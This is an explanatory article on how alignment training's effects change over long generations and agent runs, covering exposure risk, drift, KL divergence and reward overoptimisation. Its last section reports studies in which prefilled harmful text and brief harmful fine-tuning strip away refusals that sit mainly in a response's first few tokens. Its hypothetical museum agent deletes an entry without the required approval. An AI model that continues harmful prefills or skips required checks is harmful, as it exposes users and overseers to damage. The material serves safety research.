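# How alignment effects change as generations and agent trajectories grow longer

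## How outputs grow and the ways length can matter

A large language model is a program that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers first train it to predict a huge body of text, which yields a base model. They then train it to be helpful, honest and harmless, or to follow a specification they have written. This second stage, alignment training, produces an aligned model. The usual test for earlier models was one prompt and one response, according to *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Models now write answers of many thousands of tokens, talk with people for many turns and act on computers for hundreds of steps. Over such lengths, the effects of alignment training might hold steady, fade or build up. Problems might also increase only because there are more chances for them to occur.

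### From tokens to trajectories

At each position the model takes in the context, meaning all the text it can see, and computes a probability for every token it could write next. A sampling procedure picks one token and appends it, and the model computes again with the longer context. The probability of a whole output is therefore a product of one-token probabilities, which Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, writes as

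$$P(x_1,\dots,x_T)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}P(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}).$$

Token 500 depends on the 499 tokens before it, most of which the model wrote itself. If the model put a wrong figure in the second paragraph, that figure is part of what it bases the third on. The weights normally stay fixed while the model writes, so if it behaves differently at token 10,000 than at token 10, the difference comes from the context or from random sampling.

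A conversation's context grows in the same way, but with the user's messages as well as the model's replies. Earlier turns stay there in full until space runs short. Anthropic's documentation page *Context windows* gives a limit of one million tokens for the company's recent models, which can write up to 128,000 tokens in response to a single request.

An agent is a model that can also use tools. The model writes until it produces a tool call, such as a command to open a file. Outside software runs the command and inserts the result into the context, and the model continues. The software that runs this loop is called the harness, and each round of the loop is a step. A trajectory is the full record of a run, including the model's outputs, its tool calls and what the environment returned.

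A trajectory can grow longer than the model's context window. Harnesses handle this by compaction, which replaces older material with a summary or deletes it, and by smaller measures such as clearing old tool results. At step 900, an agent may therefore have only a summary of step 1, or nothing from it.

### What alignment training changes

Lambert illustrates the difference between the two kinds of model with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". A base version of Llama 3.1 gives George W. Bush and then continues with senators, executive orders and calendar trivia, as a scraped web page might. Tülu 3, which has had post-training of the sort described below, answers in two sentences and stops.

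Developers usually combine several methods to get from one to the other. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example responses, and the training signal applies token by token. Preference optimisation works on whole responses. People or other models judge which of two answers is better, and training makes the better kind more probable. In the best-known version, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a second model learns to predict those judgements, and its score serves as the reward. Direct preference optimisation does not use a separate reward model. Reinforcement learning can also base the reward on a program's check of the output, such as whether a mathematical answer is right or code runs. For agents, the reward may come only at the end of a trajectory of many steps.

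These methods differ in how much of a long run the training signal covers. In the standard RLHF set-up, as Lambert describes it, an episode is one prompt and one completion, and the completion does not affect the next prompt. A model trained only this way has never had its reward depend on its behaviour at turn 60 of a conversation shaped by its own first 59 replies. It may still behave well there, but only if its training generalises, as training often does. Training on whole trajectories reduces this reliance on generalisation, at least up to the lengths included in training.

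### Measuring the change at one choice

Every training method changes the model's weights, which in turn changes its next-token probabilities. The size of that change at a single position is usually measured by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence.

Suppose a user has asked for something borderline and only two next tokens are possible, "Sorry" and "Sure". The base model gives each a probability of 0.5. The aligned model gives "Sorry" 0.9 and "Sure" 0.1. For each token, take the logarithm of the ratio between the aligned and the base probability, then average, weighting by how often the aligned model picks that token:

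$$0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{0.5}+0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.5}\approx 0.529-0.161\approx 0.37.$$

The unit is the nat, which is based on natural logarithms. Suppose an observer does not know which of the two models is writing. Seeing the aligned model make this one choice gives the observer 0.37 nats of evidence on average, which multiplies the odds that the aligned model is the writer by about 1.4.

The order of the two models matters, since weighting by the base model's probabilities gives about 0.51 nats for the same pair. The measure also doesn't show whether the change was an improvement, since an aligned model that put 0.9 on "Sure" would get the same 0.37. The comparison model varies too. Many RLHF implementations subtract a KL penalty from the reward to keep the model from moving too far from a reference model, but that reference is most often the model after supervised fine-tuning, so a KL figure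 from such a run is usually not a distance from the base model.

This is per-token KL. Its expected sum over a whole output is the sequence KL, which can be large for a long text even when the change at each position is slight.

### More steps at the same risk

The simplest way for length to matter requires no change in the model at all. Say an agent has a fixed 0.1% chance of breaking a rule at each step. It gets through one step cleanly with probability 0.999, and through 1,000 steps with probability 0.999 multiplied by itself 1,000 times, which is about 0.37. The chance of at least one violation is the remainder, about 63%. In general, with a chance *h* at each of *n* steps,

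$$P(\text{at least one violation})=1-(1-h)^n.$$

The same agent has a 1% chance of a violation over 10 steps, 9.5% over 100 and more than 99% over 5,000. To keep the chance over 1,000 steps to 1%, a developer would have to cut the risk at each step a hundredfold, to about one in 100,000.

This is the exposure effect, in which the chance of at least one failure rises with the number of steps while the risk at each step stays the same. It does not require a long context, since a thousand separate one-step jobs, each in a fresh context, have the same 63% chance of at least one failure. Anthropic applies the same arithmetic to repeated attempts at a task, where an agent that succeeds 75% of the time succeeds three times in a row only about 42% of the time.

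Steps in an agent run plainly aren't independent, but multiplying probabilities like this can still give a lower bound on the chance of a violation. *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the hazard, which is the chance of failing at the next step given no failure so far. If the hazard never drops below *h*, whatever has happened up to that point, then the chance of a violation within *n* steps is at least the figure in the formula. The floor is necessary because the risk might otherwise fade as the run continues. If the hazard started at 0.1% and halved at every step, even an endless run would have only about a 0.2% chance of a violation.

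Their *n* also counts only opportunities to break the rule, not every step. An agent that reads 1,000 web pages but cannot delete anything has had no opportunity to delete the wrong file.

*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of work on long-running agents, describes independent errors at a constant rate as a useful null model rather than an established law. Testing that model requires the hazard at each step, because a rising curve of total failures is not enough to show whether the hazard is changing. Over 1,000 steps, a hazard that climbs steadily from 0.1% to 0.3% gives an 86% chance of at least one violation, the same as a constant hazard of 0.2%.

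Researchers have a couple of ways to get at that rate. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, score each step by whether the model updated its state correctly from wherever it stood, and keep that score separate from whether the whole task has been free of mistakes so far. Another is to put one fixed set of test cases to the agent at different points in its history, the approach in *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026), so that a change in the incoming work cannot pass for a change in the agent. (That paper uses "exposure" for the amount of past material in an agent's memory, which is a different thing from the exposure effect.)

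### Changes in the behaviour itself

The other three effects all involve a change in what happens at each step.

Dilution is the weakening of an instruction's or a trained behaviour's influence as other text fills the context. The model could still quote the instruction if asked, but the context now also holds, say, 200,000 tokens of other material. Anthropic's documentation calls the general decline in accuracy and recall as the token count grows "context rot", and Anthropic's *Context editing* warns that irrelevant content degrades a model's focus. Compaction can remove a rule from the context entirely if the summary leaves it out, which is loss rather than dilution. Shen and colleagues treat context growth as a possible influence on the hazard, which seems right, since a longer context need not weaken every instruction.

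Drift is a change in the model's typical behaviour at each step as a run continues, with its weights unchanged. The term covers any such change regardless of cause, and dilution can be one of several causes. *Drift No More?* (Dongre, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes context drift, in which the model loses or garbles relevant information, from alignment drift, in which it departs from the intended policies or values. An agent could show either without the other. Drift also doesn't have to keep growing. In the paper's mathematical model, random disturbances change the distance from the intended behaviour at each turn, but a restoring force can reduce that distance when it gets large, and it then settles around some level.

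Compounding occurs when one error makes later errors more likely or more serious. It can happen through the environment, as when an agent corrupts a file and then relies on it. It can also happen through the context alone, because a model tends to continue in the manner of its own earlier output, including its errors. This tendency is called self-conditioning. An agent can stop an error from compounding by noticing and repairing it.

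### One run, four explanations

Suppose a museum asks an agent to clean up duplicate entries in its catalogue and tells it to check with the registrar before deleting any entry. The agent compares one pair of entries per step. For 739 steps, it either leaves the pair alone or asks the registrar. At step 740, it deletes an entry for a bronze lamp without asking.

If length matters only through exposure, the earlier record shows nothing unusual. The agent asks as readily at step 700 as at step 7, in much the same words. Over many repeats of the job, runs that reach step 100 without a failure are as likely to fail at the next step as runs that reach step 900 without one. Step 740 would carry the same risk if it were the first step of a new job.

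If dilution is the cause, the agent would send fewer requests to the registrar as catalogue entries accumulate in the context, and the decline would come sooner in runs with long entries. Restating the rule at step 739 would lead the agent to ask again. Adding the same amount of harmless catalogue text before the first pair would make the agent more likely to skip the question even there.

With drift, the record shows changes in the agent's routine behavior well before anything goes wrong. Around step 20, the agent compares dates, materials and provenance, and writes the registrar a full explanation. By step 500, it compares titles and sends one line. No single mistake caused this, and the agent may still state the rule correctly when asked. The record alone would not be enough to determine why the agent's behavior changed. Dilution would be the likely cause if restating the rule made the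 agent thorough again; otherwise, the likely cause would be some other feature of the long run.

When errors compound, they start from an earlier mistake. At step 212, the agent wrongly judges two lamps to be the same object and copies the details of one into the entry for the other. The record has no errors before that step. Later errors cluster around lamps because later comparisons use the bad entry, and at step 740 the second lamp's remaining entry looks like an obvious leftover. Correcting step 212 and rerunning the steps after it removes most of these errors.

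The deletion is the same in all four cases, so telling them apart requires repeated runs, or reruns with one thing changed. A real run may well combine several of them. For example, if the rule slowly weakens, the risk of deletion at each step rises, and a long job has more steps at which the deletion can happen.

### Four kinds of length

Studies of "long" behaviour vary at least four different quantities.

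Response tokens are the text of a single answer. The model writes them without interruption, so no new outside input can correct or mislead it while it writes.

The model also generates reasoning tokens itself, but it writes them before the answer, in separate blocks, as Anthropic's *Building with extended thinking* describes. By default, Anthropic's newer models keep reasoning from earlier turns in the context, while the API for its older models removes it, so two models that reason at equal length can carry very different amounts of reasoning into later turns. When training rewards only the final answer, it also shapes the reasoning less directly than the answer.

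Each conversation turn adds input from a user, who may correct the model, pressure it repeatedly or change the subject. If a model gives in after 50 turns with a persistent user, the user's persistence may explain this better than the number of turns. The result would then predict little about how the model behaves over 50 tool calls.

An agent interacts with an environment, and tool results can fill most of its context with text that neither the model nor the user wrote. Developers typically don't train the model to predict that text. The agent's actions also have effects outside the text, some of them irreversible.

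In practice, these quantities don't always grow together. One turn can contain many steps, so Sinha and colleagues vary the number of turns and the number of steps per turn separately. Chen and colleagues similarly distinguish between the number of actions a task requires, the number of tokens a model can attend to and whether a system retains information over time. An agent can work through a very long task in a short context if its harness summarises heavily.

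So a figure such as "100,000 tokens" could refer to one very long answer, 40 turns of conversation or a dozen steps with bulky tool results. The scope for dilution might be similar in all three, but the *n* in the exposure formula would differ, and so would the harm that a single bad choice could do.

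## How KL divergence adds up over a sequence

In the "Sorry" or "Sure" example, alignment training moved the model 0.37 nats from its base at a single position. A whole answer has hundreds or thousands of positions, and their divergences add up according to an exact rule.

### The chain rule

Write $p$ for the aligned model, $q$ for the base model, $y=(y_1,\dots,y_T)$ for an output and $s_t$ for all the text in the context just before token $t$. Each model's probability for the output is a product of one-token probabilities, so the logarithm of the ratio between them is a sum:

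$$\ln\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln\frac{p(y_t\mid s_t)}{q(y_t\mid s_t)}.$$

Now average both sides over the outputs that the aligned model writes. The left side becomes the sequence KL, by definition. For each term on the right, hold the preceding text fixed and average over the next token, which the aligned model draws from its own distribution. That average is the per-token KL at the position, so

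$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot\mid s_t)\,\|\,q(\cdot\mid s_t)\big).$$

The proof does not require the tokens to be independent. *Distill Where the Student Goes* (2026), a paper on training models to answer in other languages from English sources, gives the same proof. It adds that the identity stays exact for outputs of varying length if the end-of-text marker counts as a token.

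The average is taken over the aligned model's own outputs. If the aligned model opens with a refusal, every later term compares how the two models would continue that refusal, even if the base model would rarely have started one. Two models can therefore assign similar next-token probabilities at token 50 and still write completely different answers to the same prompt.

Tool results are in an agent's context but add no terms of their own. The environment returns a given result with the same probability whichever model made the call, so those probabilities cancel in the ratio. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (Zhang, 2026) also counts only the tokens the model generated. If the model wrote 8,000 tokens of a 200,000-token trajectory, there are 8,000 terms.

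### A rising total and a falling mean

Suppose alignment training produces a KL divergence of 0.5 nats on each of the first five tokens of an answer and 0.002 nats on each later token. The total after $T \ge 5$ tokens is $2.5+0.002\,(T-5)$ nats.

| Tokens | Total KL (nats) | Mean per token | Share from the first five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 100% |
| 100 | 2.7 | 0.027 | 93% |
| 1,000 | 4.5 | 0.0045 | 56% |
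| 10,000 | 22.5 | 0.0022 | 11% |

The model's per-token KL does not change after the fifth token, but its total KL rises with length while its mean KL falls. Someone who plots the total will conclude that the effect of alignment training accumulates, while someone who plots the mean will conclude that length dilutes it, and both are right. The mean falls only because the higher KL of the first five tokens is averaged over more tokens, so the decline is not evidence that any instruction is losing influence.

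As evidence of which model wrote the text, the total from 100 tokens typically multiplies the odds by 15. From 10,000 tokens the factor is about 6 billion, although no late token gives away anything much by itself. But to find out whether the model behaves differently late in an answer, a researcher needs the per-token KL at each position. (The figures above are invented for the arithmetic.)

### Whether the cost must grow with length

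Per-token KL is never negative, so the running total for a given model can't fall as an answer continues. It can stop rising, though.

In the "Sorry" or "Sure" example, if the aligned model continues exactly as the base model would have from the same word, every later term is zero. The sequence KL is then 0.37 nats whether the answer runs to 10 tokens or 10,000, even though that one token determines whether the user gets a refusal or full instructions. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the general point that a tiny but well-aimed change can alter a model's behaviour substantially while adding little KL.

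A summed KL penalty can even push training towards changes of this kind. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) considers reasoning models whose reward depends only on whether their final answer matches the majority of sampled answers. Changing the reasoning adds a penalty at every changed token, while changing the short final answer adds only a few. The model can therefore get the reward with the smallest penalty by leaving the reasoning alone and changing the answer.

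*The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis* (2026) splits a reasoning trajectory into stretches of writing and one-token decisions about whether to stop or try again. Each decision adds one term to the sequence's KL divergence, while a stretch of writing adds one term per token. If training changed only the decisions, the total would grow with the number of decisions, and 40 decisions at 0.37 nats each would add up to about 15 nats.

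Best-of-n sampling is a cleaner case, because it leaves the weights alone. The base model writes *n* complete answers, a reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the top score. Papers on alignment long gave the resulting KL as

$$\ln n-\frac{n-1}{n},$$

with an equals sign. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that it is an upper bound. Length does not appear in it, and the reason is simple. An answer can win only if it is among the *n* drawn, so selection can multiply its probability by *n* at most, and that alone keeps the KL at or below $\ln n$. Picking the best of 1,000 costs at most 5.9 nats for a one-line reply and for a novel.

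Their counterexample to the equality has two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. As *n* grows, the better one almost always wins and the true KL levels off at $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats, while the formula keeps rising (it gives 3.6 at *n* = 100). The formula and the true KL differ by at most $2n(n-1)\delta$, where $\delta$ is the probability of the most likely single output. Long answers have a tiny $\delta$. If no token had a probability above 0.9, any particular 1,000-token answer would have a probability below $10^{-45}$, and the formula would be practically exact. Longer answers therefore make the formula more accurate but don't increase its value. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) gives conditions for strict equality: no two outputs share a reward, there are infinitely many possible outputs, and the rewards have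 a continuous, strictly increasing distribution.

All this holds for one selection per output. A harness that picked the best of four candidate actions at each of 100 steps could accumulate 64 nats of KL divergence.

Training against a KL penalty also has a ceiling, provided the reward comes once per output. Let $r(y)$ be the reward and $\beta$ the weight on the penalty. Training tries to maximise

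$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}[r(y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q),$$

where $q$ is now whatever reference model the developer has chosen. The best possible $p$ gives each output a probability proportional to $q(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$. The reference model's own score on this objective is just its average reward, since its KL from itself is zero. The optimum $p^*$ can't score lower than that, and rearranging gives

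$$\mathrm{KL}(p^*\|\,q)\le\frac{\mathbb{E}_{p^*}[r]-\mathbb{E}_{q}[r]}{\beta}\le\frac{r_{\max}-r_{\min}}{\beta}.$$

With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\beta=0.1$, the ceiling is 10 nats, for 100 tokens or 100,000.

This covers the optimum and any other model that does at least as well as the reference on the penalised objective, but a training run might not reach such a model. Gao and colleagues point out that some changes to a model raise its KL without improving the reward. Most reward models have no built-in maximum score, as Mroueh notes, so the range may be wide. Zhang shows that solving a penalised problem separately at each token generally leads to a different model from solving it once for the whole response.

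When every step is rewarded, the upper limit on KL grows with the number of steps. If each of $T$ steps can earn up to $B$, the total reward can vary by $TB$ and the limit becomes $TB/\beta$. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) derives this limit for methods that steer a base model with a reward at each token. The KL doesn't have to grow with the limit, but it does in some simple cases. Given 100 unrelated choices, each with its own reward strong enough to move it from even odds to 90–10, the optimal policy makes all 100 changes, for a total KL of 37 nats. In these cases, the KL depends on the number of separately rewarded or separately selected choices, and a long output may contain one such choice or thousands.

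### KL as a budget

Gao and colleagues described KL as "a resource to be spent". They worked with GPT-3-era models and let a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model stand in for human judges. They trained smaller proxy reward models on its judgements, optimised against the proxies, and tracked what happened to the gold score. With $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, the gold score followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d\,(a-b\ln d),$$

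where they fitted *a* and *b* separately for each method. Both curves rise and then fall. For best-of-n the peak comes at $d=a/2b$, and beyond it further optimisation mostly exploits the proxy's errors, which is overoptimisation. The best-of-n law held up well as a forecast. They chose its form from data up to *n* = 1,000, about 6 nats, and it then predicted results up to *n* = 60,000, about 10 nats.

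Mroueh proves a general bound that explains the early square-root rise. If the rewards of the reference model's outputs have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, the average reward can rise by at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$. Quadrupling the KL therefore only doubles this limit.

Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n for similar gains, so Gao and colleagues advise against comparing methods by their KL. Adding a KL penalty did not improve the gold score at a given KL and worked much like stopping the training early, though they warn that this could depend on their settings. A KL limit also applies to the whole output, and neither law has a term for length. A limit of ten nats allows a mean of 0.1 per token in a 100-token reply but only 0.001 in a 10,000-token one. A developer who kept the same limit when moving from the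 shorter length to the longer one would tighten it a hundredfold per token, perhaps without meaning to.

The 2022 laws also left open how the right budget depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, find that the attainable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\ln M,\;K)},$$

where *M* is the number of human-style comparisons behind the proxy and *K* is the KL budget. Once *K* passes roughly $\ln M$, the comparisons can't support any more improvement, and extra optimisation risks exploiting the proxy's mistakes. The budget should therefore grow with the logarithm of the data, so ten times as many comparisons justify about 2.3 more nats.

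The tests of the data half of this law used a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy with noiseless labels, $\sqrt{\ln M}$ accounted for 99.2% of the variation in peak gain, against 80% for $\sqrt M$ and 57% for *M*. Plain $\ln M$ reached 99.0%, too close to separate it from $\sqrt{\ln M}$, though $\sqrt{\ln M}$ fit better for the larger proxies. The tests used best-of-n and a reweighting of existing samples that approximates the ideal KL-penalised model. They didn't include reinforcement learning, which used a large amount of KL in the 2022 experiments. The new law doesn't include output length either.

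### Summing or averaging the penalty

In RLHF, the reward model usually scores the output once, at the end, while the KL penalty applies to each token, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes. The penalty can therefore grow with length while the score does not. *Distill Where the Student Goes* points out that the summed KL equals the per-token mean times the length $T$, so a weight of $\beta$ on the sum acts like a weight of $\beta T$ on the mean.

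Suppose $\beta$ is 0.05 and the model's KL divergence from the reference averages 0.002 nats per token. The penalty lowers the reward by 0.01 for a 100-token answer and by 1.0 for a 10,000-token answer, which is the maximum reward on a scale from 0 to 1. A summed penalty in the reward therefore favours short answers and keeps long ones much closer to the reference at each token.

Averaging over tokens removes this bias, which is why *Distill Where the Student Goes* uses it. But it gives weaker control over the whole output. A mean of 0.002 nats per token incurs the same penalty at any length, but it adds up to 0.2 nats over 100 tokens and 20 nats over 10,000. Averaging also makes the penalty for an isolated change very small. The 0.37-nat "Sorry" decision adds 0.0037 to the mean of a 100-token answer and 0.000037 to that of a 10,000-token one. This second problem seems more worrying for agents,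 since one tool call can matter more than all the text around it.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) warns that a word split into more tokens can attract a larger total penalty. However, if two ways of splitting text describe the same two distributions over whole texts, the sequence KL is the same for both. The mean per token will still differ, so means from models with different tokenisers aren't directly comparable.

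A similar issue affects the main training signal. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common method for training reasoning models, compares several answers to the same prompt. It averages the loss, including the KL term, within each answer and then across answers, so a token in a 10,000-token answer has a hundredth of the weight of a token in a 100-token answer. *DAPO* (2025), a training recipe from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong, instead gives every token in the batch equal weight. The old averaging did too little to correct very long answers full of gibberish or repetition, and answers kept getting longer. The change added only one point on the AIME mathematics competition but made training steadier.

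### Dropping the penalty or moving the reference

DAPO uses no KL penalty. It argues that RLHF aims to adjust a model's behaviour while keeping it close to the initial model, whereas a model learning to reason at length has to move far from its starting point. DAPO also uses a program to check the final answer, so there is no learned reward model whose errors training could exploit. This removes much of the reason to limit KL divergence. The recipe reached 50 points on AIME 2024 with outputs of up to 20,480 tokens.

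That is decent evidence that long-reasoning training can work without the penalty, but weak evidence about the effect of removing it, because the published step-by-step comparison doesn't include that change. Training also started from a base model, which had no alignment training to lose.

NVIDIA's *Scaling Up RL* (2025) keeps a small KL penalty, weighted at 0.0001, and suggests that the argument for removing it applies mostly to base models. Its 1.5-billion-parameter model could already write coherent reasoning before reinforcement learning began, and the penalty helped keep training stable and outputs varied. Over a long run, however, the KL term can dominate the loss and slow learning. NVIDIA therefore periodically replaced the reference model with a recent copy of the model in training, usually when test scores fell or stopped improving. One such reset restored coding performance after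 a sharp drop.

Zhang goes further and uses no fixed reference, measuring KL at each update from whichever copy of the model produced the data. With a moving reference of either sort, the KL term limits how fast the model changes but not how far it eventually goes. Resetting the reference returns the measured KL to zero, even though the model is still just as far from its original starting point.

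Even a KL penalty against a fixed reference model may only delay collapse. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) trained coding models on rewards derived from signals such as the model's own certainty. Models trained this way are prone to collapse into degenerate answers, and a KL penalty with a weight of 0.005 delayed the collapse but did not prevent it.

### Bounds that grow with the square of length

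Length also causes problems in the theory of reinforcement learning, even between models that are much closer together. A training system often computes an update using outputs from a slightly older copy of the model, or from the same copy running on different software. It uses those outputs to estimate how much the update will raise the reward, and the estimate is reliable only while the two copies stay close. The trust region is the region in which theorists can guarantee an improvement.

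The classical guarantee multiplies two quantities at each position *t*. One is how far the copies' next-token probabilities can differ, at most $\varepsilon$. The other is the chance that the copies have already written different text by then, at most $(t-1)\varepsilon$. Adding these products over *T* positions gives something proportional to $T^2$. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*, put the resulting limit on the error at

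$$T(T-1)\,\delta$$

for rewards between 0 and 1, where $\delta$ is the largest per-token KL in any context. If $\delta$ is 0.0001, the limit is 0.99 for 100 tokens and 1,677 for 4,096 tokens. As the average reward can't change by more than 1, the second figure rules nothing out. It doesn't show that training on long outputs goes wrong, only that this piece of theory offers no assurance about it. (A quadratic bound in imitation learning has a similar origin.)

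Li and colleagues derive tighter limits. One grows as $T^{1.5}$ and gives 35 in the same example. Another grows in proportion to *T* and gives 8.2, or 4.1 with more detailed measurements of how far the two copies differ. All three values are far below 1,677 but still above 1. The linear limit is $2T\sqrt{\delta K}$, where *K* is the sequence KL between the copies, so it is informative only when the copies are very close. At 4,096 tokens, $\delta=0.00001$ and $K=0.001$ would reduce it to 0.82.

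*Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proves a bound that depends on the expected sum of the token-level differences, with no separate factor for length. The bound suits long answers in which most tokens barely change. If every token differed by as much as a KL of 0.0001 allows, the bound would still be about 116 for 4,096 tokens.

They also criticise the usual practical safeguard, which clips an update when the probability of the sampled token changes by too large a factor. Raising a token's probability from 0.00001 to 0.001 is a hundredfold change and triggers clipping, even though the probability rises by only about 0.1 percentage points. A drop from 0.99 to 0.80 is 19 percentage points but can pass unclipped.

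Most of these limits depend on the largest per-token KL, and a small total doesn't guarantee that the largest is small. Li and colleagues prove this with an example in which one context occurs with probability *p* and has a KL of 1, while every other context has a KL of 0. The sequence KL is *p*, which can be arbitrarily close to zero, but the maximum stays at 1. To address this, they discard an entire output from the update if any token in it exceeds a threshold.

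### What KL leaves out

The same arithmetic shows that KL divergence is a limited measure of safety, because it doesn't account for what the outputs do. Suppose a base model acting as an agent has a one-in-a-million chance of deleting a database at each step, and training raises that to one in a thousand. The KL divergence is about 0.006 nats per step, or 5.9 nats over 1,000 steps, while the chance of at least one deletion over those steps rises from 0.1% to 63%. Picking the best of 1,000 poems by how well they rhyme can also produce a KL divergence of as much as 5.9 nats.

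A small sequence KL does limit how much the probability of any event can differ between two models. By Pinsker's inequality, the difference is at most $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$. For a single step of the database agent, this bound allows a rise of about 5 percentage points, far more than the 0.1-point rise that caused the damage. Above 2 nats the bound exceeds 1 and no longer limits the change. The model with the five high-KL opening tokens passes 2 nats at its fifth token.

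Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a low KL can be badly misleading when a reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an undeserved score falls slowly as the score grows. A model can then produce outputs with enormous undeserved scores just often enough to push its average reward arbitrarily high, while its KL from the base model stays close to zero and its usefulness doesn't improve. The open reward models they tested looked mostly light-tailed, so they showed that this could happen in principle but didn't observe it. With one of those reward models, using their best exploit in 1% of answers would have added 13 nats of KL and raised the average reward by only about 0.02.

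## Which tokens alignment training changes, and why

In the previous section's table, the first five tokens of an answer had 0.5 nats each and the later ones had almost none. Those figures were only illustrative, but researchers have found a very similar pattern in real models, especially in how they refuse harmful requests.

### Measuring a profile

To measure per-token KL by position, a researcher runs a base model and its aligned version on the same fixed text, without generating from either. At each position, both models receive the prompt and the preceding tokens of the text, and the researcher computes the KL divergence between their probabilities for the next token. Averaging over many texts gives a curve, or profile, of KL against position.

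A per-token KL curve can be computed on any text, but its meaning depends on where the text came from. If the aligned model wrote it, the values are the terms of the chain rule, and their expected sum is the sequence KL. If the text is a harmful answer that the aligned model would almost never write, the sum does not estimate the sequence KL, and the curve shows how differently the two models would continue if they were already partway into that answer.

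Low KL from the base model late in a text is a bad sign in a harmful answer but not in a refusal. In a hypothetical pair of aligned models, model A has learned to open with a refusal and to break off a harmful answer at any point, while model B has learned only to open with a refusal. On refusals, KL for both models is high at the first token and close to zero afterwards, because a base model also tends to continue a refusal once it has started. On harmful answers, model A's KL stays high because it would break off where the base model would continue, while model B's KL falls to nearly zero.

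### A concentration at the start

*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023), an early study of this kind, took aligned models' answers to 1,000 varied instructions and checked where the base model ranked each token. On average, the base model ranked the aligned model's token first at 77.7% of positions and in its top three at 92.2%. For three pairs of 7-billion-parameter models, only 5% to 7% of tokens fell outside the top three. Many of these were stylistic words, such as "However" and "Here", or words of caution and refusal, such as "cannot" and "sorry". The two models mostly agreed on tokens that stated facts. The KL divergence between the models also fell as the answers went on.

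However, training can change a token's probability without changing its rank. If the base model gives "Sorry" a probability of 0.55 and the aligned model gives it 0.9, both rank it first, but the KL is 0.29 nats and the probability of "Sure" has dropped from 0.45 to 0.1. The 77.7% is therefore the share of positions where both models rank the same token first, not the share that training left unchanged.

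The KL may also fall because the base model can pick up the assistant's style from the context, which by token 100 contains 99 tokens in that style. Lin and colleagues used this effect by prompting base models with three worked examples and some general instructions. On their tests, strong base models prompted this way matched or beat some aligned models of the time.

Harmful answers are more informative text for studying safety. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025) collected answers to 330 harmful requests from a version of GPT-3.5 without working safeguards. They then ran the base and aligned versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B over those answers. For both pairs, the KL divergence between the base and aligned models was much higher on the first few tokens than on later ones. Qi, Panda and colleagues call this shallow safety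 alignment, meaning training has changed mainly the first few output tokens, enough to produce a basic refusal. Deep safety alignment would keep working further into a response.

A few tokens can have a large effect because a base model can already continue a refusal once it has begun. The aligned Llama opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" for 96.1% of the requests. Qi and colleagues gave the base models openings like these, let the models continue, and had GPT-4 judge whether the result was harmful.

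| Opening supplied to the base model | Harmful answers, Llama-2-7B | Harmful answers, Gemma-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I cannot" | 16.4% | 8.7% |
| "I cannot fulfill" | 5.4% | 2.7% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

Three words gave an unaligned Llama most of the apparent safety of its aligned version. It still gave harmful answers 5.4% of the time, while the aligned version gave none in this test. The result is close to the earlier example, but not identical to it, in which two models differ only in how they choose between "Sorry" and "Sure".

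A change confined to the opening is easier to bypass. When a response already began with harmful text, the aligned models' rate of harmful continuations rose from near zero to over 50%. Such a change is also easy to undo. Six steps of further training on harmful examples raised the aligned Llama's rate of harmful responses from 1.5% to 87.9%, and the first few tokens again changed the most.

Later models have had the same weakness. *Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) tested a range of them, including OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss, on responses that already contained harmful text. After 25 tokens of harmful text, refusal rates fell from about 100% to below 10%. Claude Sonnet 4 was more resistant, but it refused less than 25% of the time after 100 tokens. These tests measure refusals, not KL, so they show that the behaviour is shallow but not how much training changed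 the model's predictions at each position.

### Why the opening changes most

Qi and colleagues point to a lack of training on responses that start helping with a harmful request and then refuse. People almost never write example responses like this. RLHF scores responses the model writes itself, so once the model nearly always opens with a refusal, it hardly ever produces the harmful openings from which it could learn to recover. Suppose one response in 1,000 opens by complying, and 90% of those turn out harmful. Fixing all of them would raise the share of acceptable responses by only 0.09 percentage points.

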